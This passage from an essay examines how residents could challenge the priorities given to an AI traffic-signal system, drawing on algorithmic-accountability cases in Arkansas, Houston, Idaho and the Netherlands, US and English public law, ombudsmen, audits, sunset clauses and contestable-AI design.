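To challenge how the model interpreted a priority, a resident would need someone to rerun the system with only the disputed wording changed. If "moving, including people on foot" produces shorter waits for pedestrians than "moving", the model had been giving them less weight under the original wording, or none. That might not be an error, because "moving" can reasonably mean traffic, and her dispute would then be with the council that didn't define the word. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation won't help her, because it excludes systems that run road traffic.

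A pattern of unequal waits is harder to interpret. If people wait 45 seconds to cross in the east and 30 in the west, wider roads in the east may explain the gap, so a fair comparison would match crossings of similar width and traffic. But if the city built its widest roads through its poorest districts, matching by width hides the effect of that decision.

### Four disputes over public algorithms

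The closest legal precedents for a dispute over a signal's priorities come from welfare and schools.

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home disabled people would get under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into tiers with fixed hours. Those who sued alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of the state supreme court's 2017 decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Some went without food or stayed in soiled clothing, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

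Seven people sued in January 2017, arguing that the state's public notice had never mentioned the new method. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state said in its defence that federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. The court found that the seven would probably win on the notice argument, so they didn't have to show that the tool was bad. It upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, without making them go through the department's own appeals first.

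In May 2018 a judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. A week later he again ordered it to stop, and to explain why he should not hold it in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The programme served about 8,800 people. A resident could make the same argument against a priority statement only where the law requires notice of a new one, which it usually doesn't for traffic signals.

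The central issue in the Houston teachers' case was whether anyone could check a result. The school district rated teachers with a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results, and it aimed to remove at least 85 percent of those rated ineffective. SAS kept its method secret even from the district. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas records the school district's admissions that it never audited the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The school district also would not promptly fix a known mistake, because correcting one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the scores for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

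If engineers change when one coordinated signal turns green to help a single crossing, they may break the green wave at the next junction, so a vendor could resist fixing complaints one at a time.

The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure proceed but did not make SAS reveal its method. He wrote that the right remedy for a secret algorithm incompatible with fair procedure was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He dismissed the claim that the scores were irrational because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools, although Education Week (2017) reported concern that teachers of English learners and of high achievers risked lower scores. The district settled by restricting its use of the scores, creating a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisals, and paying $237,000 in legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT.

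In Idaho, software set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, and appealing a budget was almost useless. The state had built the software from only 733 of 3,512 records, mainly because the others contained errors or gaps. State staff estimated that it gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little. Human reviewers had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered, but the state had abolished that review.

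The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the remaining ways to challenge a budget. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and gave no reasons for refusing. Participants could not use the booklet behind their scores as evidence, because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. Hearing officers could send a case back but could not change a budget. About 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help with appeals.

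The judge found that both the unreliable tool and the weak appeals process violated the right to due process, and gave the state 90 days to produce four plans: to let people use the booklet in appeals, to find each person a committed representative before confirming a cut, to define "health and safety", and to improve and regularly test the tool. The civil liberties group ACLU of Idaho reports that another judge later ruled that a publisher's secrecy policy could not keep the manual for a possible replacement tool from participants throughout their appeals. The group's page on the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, says that the state had still not introduced a fair new system when the court appointed a special master in 2024, eight years after the settlement, to speed things up.

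In the Netherlands, the government's SyRI system linked work, tax, housing, benefits and other records to pick out people for fraud investigations. The Hague District Court (2020) held that the law behind it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Outsiders could not verify the risk model, and the state did not routinely tell people that it had flagged them. The court ruled that the law had no binding effect for the groups that sued or the people they represented, but refused to order the government to disclose its models. The government did not appeal, and several cities, including Rotterdam, had stopped using the system while the case was pending, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

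### A harm measured in seconds

In each of these disputes, a court could identify people who stood to lose care at home, a job that the employer could end only by a fair procedure, or the privacy of their records. A traffic signal, by contrast, causes small, repeated delays for everyone who arrives at it.

A delay at a crossing can do substantial harm in total without giving any one person much reason to go to court. Someone who loses 30 seconds there twice a day, 250 days a year, loses a little over four hours, worth about $83 at $20 an hour. The Idaho judge awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $400,000 in fees before the case was over. If 200 people an hour use the crossing for ten hours every day, and each loses 30 seconds, together they lose about 6,000 hours a year.

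Signal timing also has no correct answer to compare it with. An Idaho participant could say that her budget didn't cover the care she needed, and a Houston teacher could say that SAS had used the wrong test results. But a pedestrian who waits 50 seconds can't show a mistake unless the city has said how long she should wait. Publishing a maximum average wait, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, does, would give her a standard to hold the city to, even if a court would not enforce it.

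### A street in Denver and all of Denver

Two US Supreme Court decisions show when the Constitution entitles people to a hearing. In the first, Denver had paved a street and planned to charge the owners of nearby land. It invited written objections and promised to hear them. The owners filed a long list of complaints, including that the charge was too high and that some land gained less than other land. The city council then met without telling them and approved the charges, stating that nobody had objected to how it divided the cost.

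In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down charges that Denver had imposed on property owners for paving a street. The owners had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". But the court also held that Denver could decide to pave the street without hearing from them. The right to a hearing began when the city worked out what particular owners had to pay.

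In the second decision, *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court refused Denver's property owners a hearing over the state's higher valuations. The court explained that the paving charge had concerned a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds", while the higher valuation applied a single principle to everyone. It thought government could not go on if every decision of that kind required individual argument.

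The Constitution's guarantee probably doesn't help a wheelchair user who can't cross a 45-foot street in 20 seconds. Like the paving owners, she is affected exceptionally and for a reason particular to her, but no official has made a decision about her, as the council did about each piece of land. The guarantee also covers only life, liberty and property, and a few more seconds of crossing time are probably none of these.

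Her claim would be stronger if the city had promised her those seconds. In Singapore, older and disabled pedestrians can tap a card at some crossings to get extra time. If an American city ran a similar scheme and cancelled her card, it would have taken away an individual benefit, and she could reasonably demand a hearing.

The second decision applies almost exactly to a district where people always wait longer. Its residents could argue that the city had singled them out, but the state had also singled out Denver, and the property owners there still lost. The court expected those owners to use their political power instead. That works for a district with enough voters to worry a council, but much less well for schoolchildren or for commuters who vote in another town.

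### Standing, disability and discrimination

A person also needs standing, meaning a sufficient stake, before a court will consider her claim. US federal courts require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. The injury can be small, so someone who uses a crossing every day could probably challenge its timing, but she would struggle to challenge a priority at junctions she never uses. English courts require a "sufficient interest". They also generally expect a claim promptly, within three months at most, and residents could easily fail to notice a gradual change in waiting times for that long.

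Organisations can sometimes get past these obstacles. The Houston teachers' union, with over 6,100 members, sued alongside nine individual teachers. The Hague District Court accepted several interest groups as claimants but turned away two citizens who could not show that SyRI had processed data about them, which was hard for individuals to prove because the government did not publish which data each project used. A pedestrians' association or disability group would similarly be better placed to bring a challenge than one resident timing signals, particularly over a pattern across a whole city.

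The wheelchair user's best case is under disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires a city to make reasonable changes to its services for disabled people unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. Courts in New York and Chicago have applied disability law to the information that signals give blind people, but not to crossing times. An engineer can lengthen the crossing time by changing one number. If pedestrians can get the extra time by holding the button, other people wait longer only when someone needs it. The city might still argue that its standard time is adequate or that a refuge in the middle of the road would serve her equally well.

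English law requires councils to anticipate the needs of disabled people instead of waiting for one of them to complain. A resident could also argue that the council breached the public sector equality duty by failing to consider disabled people when it adopted the priority. If she won on that point, a court would usually make the council reconsider, but the council could lawfully reach the same decision again.

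Race discrimination is harder to prove in the United States. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for Black residents of Shaw, Mississippi, where almost every home on an unpaved street belonged to a Black household. The court relied on the unequal results and did not require proof that the town had intended them. The Supreme Court disapproved of that approach in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), and constitutional claims of race discrimination now require proof of a discriminatory purpose. A council could therefore learn that its priority causes longer waits in a Black district and keep it without violating the Constitution, as long as it did not keep the priority because of that harm.

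Residents can bring a discrimination claim under English law without proving intent. If a priority puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the council has to show that the priority is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing congestion would count as a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about whether the council could have reduced it with less harm. Residents would need simulations of other priorities to make their case, and only the council or its vendor can easily run them.

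### Petitions, ombudsmen and audits

Residents who object to the priority statement itself are usually better off asking the council to change it than suing. A petition costs little and needs no proof of injury. But Boston's dispute over school start times suggests that petitions work better for blocking a change than for designing a replacement.

England's local government ombudsman can investigate a council at no charge to the resident and recommend a remedy, which councils almost always accept. A resident can use this route if her council ignored its own crossing policy or never answered her. But the ombudsman looks for fault in how a council acted and can't overturn a decision merely because someone disagrees with it. The law also excludes matters that affect all or most people in the area. A priority for every signal in a town would probably be excluded, for much the same reason that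 Denver's property owners got no hearing.

An independent audit is the best way to investigate a suspected pattern, because an auditor can confidentially examine the vendor's prompt and the waits at every junction. Audits work best on a fixed schedule, such as every year, because a dispute then gives the city no reason to stop them. Idaho's officials knew that their tool needed recalibrating every year but didn't do it, and once the lawsuit began, lawyers advised them to stop testing and improving it.

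### Expiry dates and trials that end by themselves

These routes all require residents to act against a priority that is already in force. If the priority had an expiry date, the council would have to act to keep it. For example, the priority could lapse after two years, and the signals would return to a neutral plan unless the council looked at the measured waits and voted to renew it. Councillors might renew it without much thought, but residents would at least know when to attend the vote.

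A public trial lets residents challenge a new priority while they are living with its effects. English councils can test some traffic measures, such as closing a road to through traffic, under an experimental order that lasts up to 18 months. People can object during the first six months. Retiming a signal doesn't require such an order, but a council could voluntarily follow the same procedure.

In a much larger trial, Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city from January to July 2006, ended the charge as planned and held a referendum in September. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back. Voters in the neighbouring towns that held their own referendums mostly opposed it. The trial let people judge the charge by its real effects instead of forecasts, but it did not settle how much say commuters should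 have.

For signals, a city could add a rollback that doesn't depend on a vote. For example, the old timing could return if the average pedestrian wait at any crossing exceeded 40 seconds in two monthly counts in a row. One count would be too unreliable, because at a crossing where the true average is 38 seconds, a count of 100 people could easily give an average anywhere from 33 to 43. Restoring the old timing is rarely a technical problem. Boston's engineers, for example, reversed some of the changes that Google's tool had suggested.

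### What camera cars can teach signal designers

Amsterdam already has a working appeals process for fines from its parking camera cars. A driver has five minutes to pay after the scan. An inspector reviews unpaid cases, and if four photographs aren't enough to decide one, a colleague goes to the spot by scooter. A driver who is fined has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs, and a separate free service will write the objection.

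In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) describe this process and ask what a more open one would look like. They define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life, with a continuing exchange between the people it affects and the people who control it. Appealing a fine meets only part of this definition, because the appeal comes after the city has chosen what the cars detect. People should also be able to intervene while the city is designing the system, and their disputes should lead to improvements.

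Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. An engineer can explain a long red light by saying that the main street had the longer queue. To justify it, the city has to say why that queue mattered more than the people waiting to cross. A resident who wants the priority changed needs the justification, but a log of the model's reasoning may contain only the explanation.

Alfrink and colleagues made a video of an imaginary camera car that people could dispute, and showed it to 17 civil servants who work with AI in Amsterdam. The interviews suggested three obstacles: participants may not represent everyone else, new procedures have to fit the city's existing democratic ones, and cities lack the capacity to develop and run AI responsibly. The officials' doubts deserve attention because they know how the city works, but nobody built the car, and the study did not test whether residents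 would use its features or get anything changed.

A traffic department could start with a website more like the parking one. A resident would enter a junction and a time, and see when someone pressed the crossing button, how long the walk signal took to appear, which priority statement was in force and who had approved it. This record would not need camera images. A button marked "ask for a review" could send it to an engineer who can change the timing and must reply by a deadline.

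### Well-organised residents

The strongest practical objection to these challenges is that confident, well-connected people will make the most use of them. If an engineer gives ten more seconds to a crossing whose users complained, people elsewhere may wait longer and not know why, whereas cancelling one driver's parking fine doesn't pass it on to another. Wealthier areas already tend to make themselves heard more, as New York's reports of fallen trees and the meeting on Boston's school timetable showed. A city that retimed its signals in response to complaints could end up moving green time from poor districts to rich ones.

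Removing the formal routes wouldn't solve this, since well-connected residents can already telephone a councillor. It is better to separate the right to raise a problem from the decision about whose problem comes first. When someone complains about a crossing, the engineer could check every crossing with a similar layout and fix the ones with the longest waits, even if nobody there has complained. The number of complaints would then affect when the city checks, but not who gets more signal time. The complainant might be frustrated to find her crossing tenth on the list, but that order would be fair to the people who wait longer at other crossings.

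The Idaho ruling suggests a second remedy, providing help instead of assuming people will find it. The judge refused to rely on volunteers and required a committed representative for each person facing a cut. A city can't appoint one for every pedestrian, but it could pay a disability group or a tenants' association to bring complaints for people who wouldn't bring their own. The city could also measure the wait at 20 randomly chosen crossings each year and treat any long wait as a complaint.
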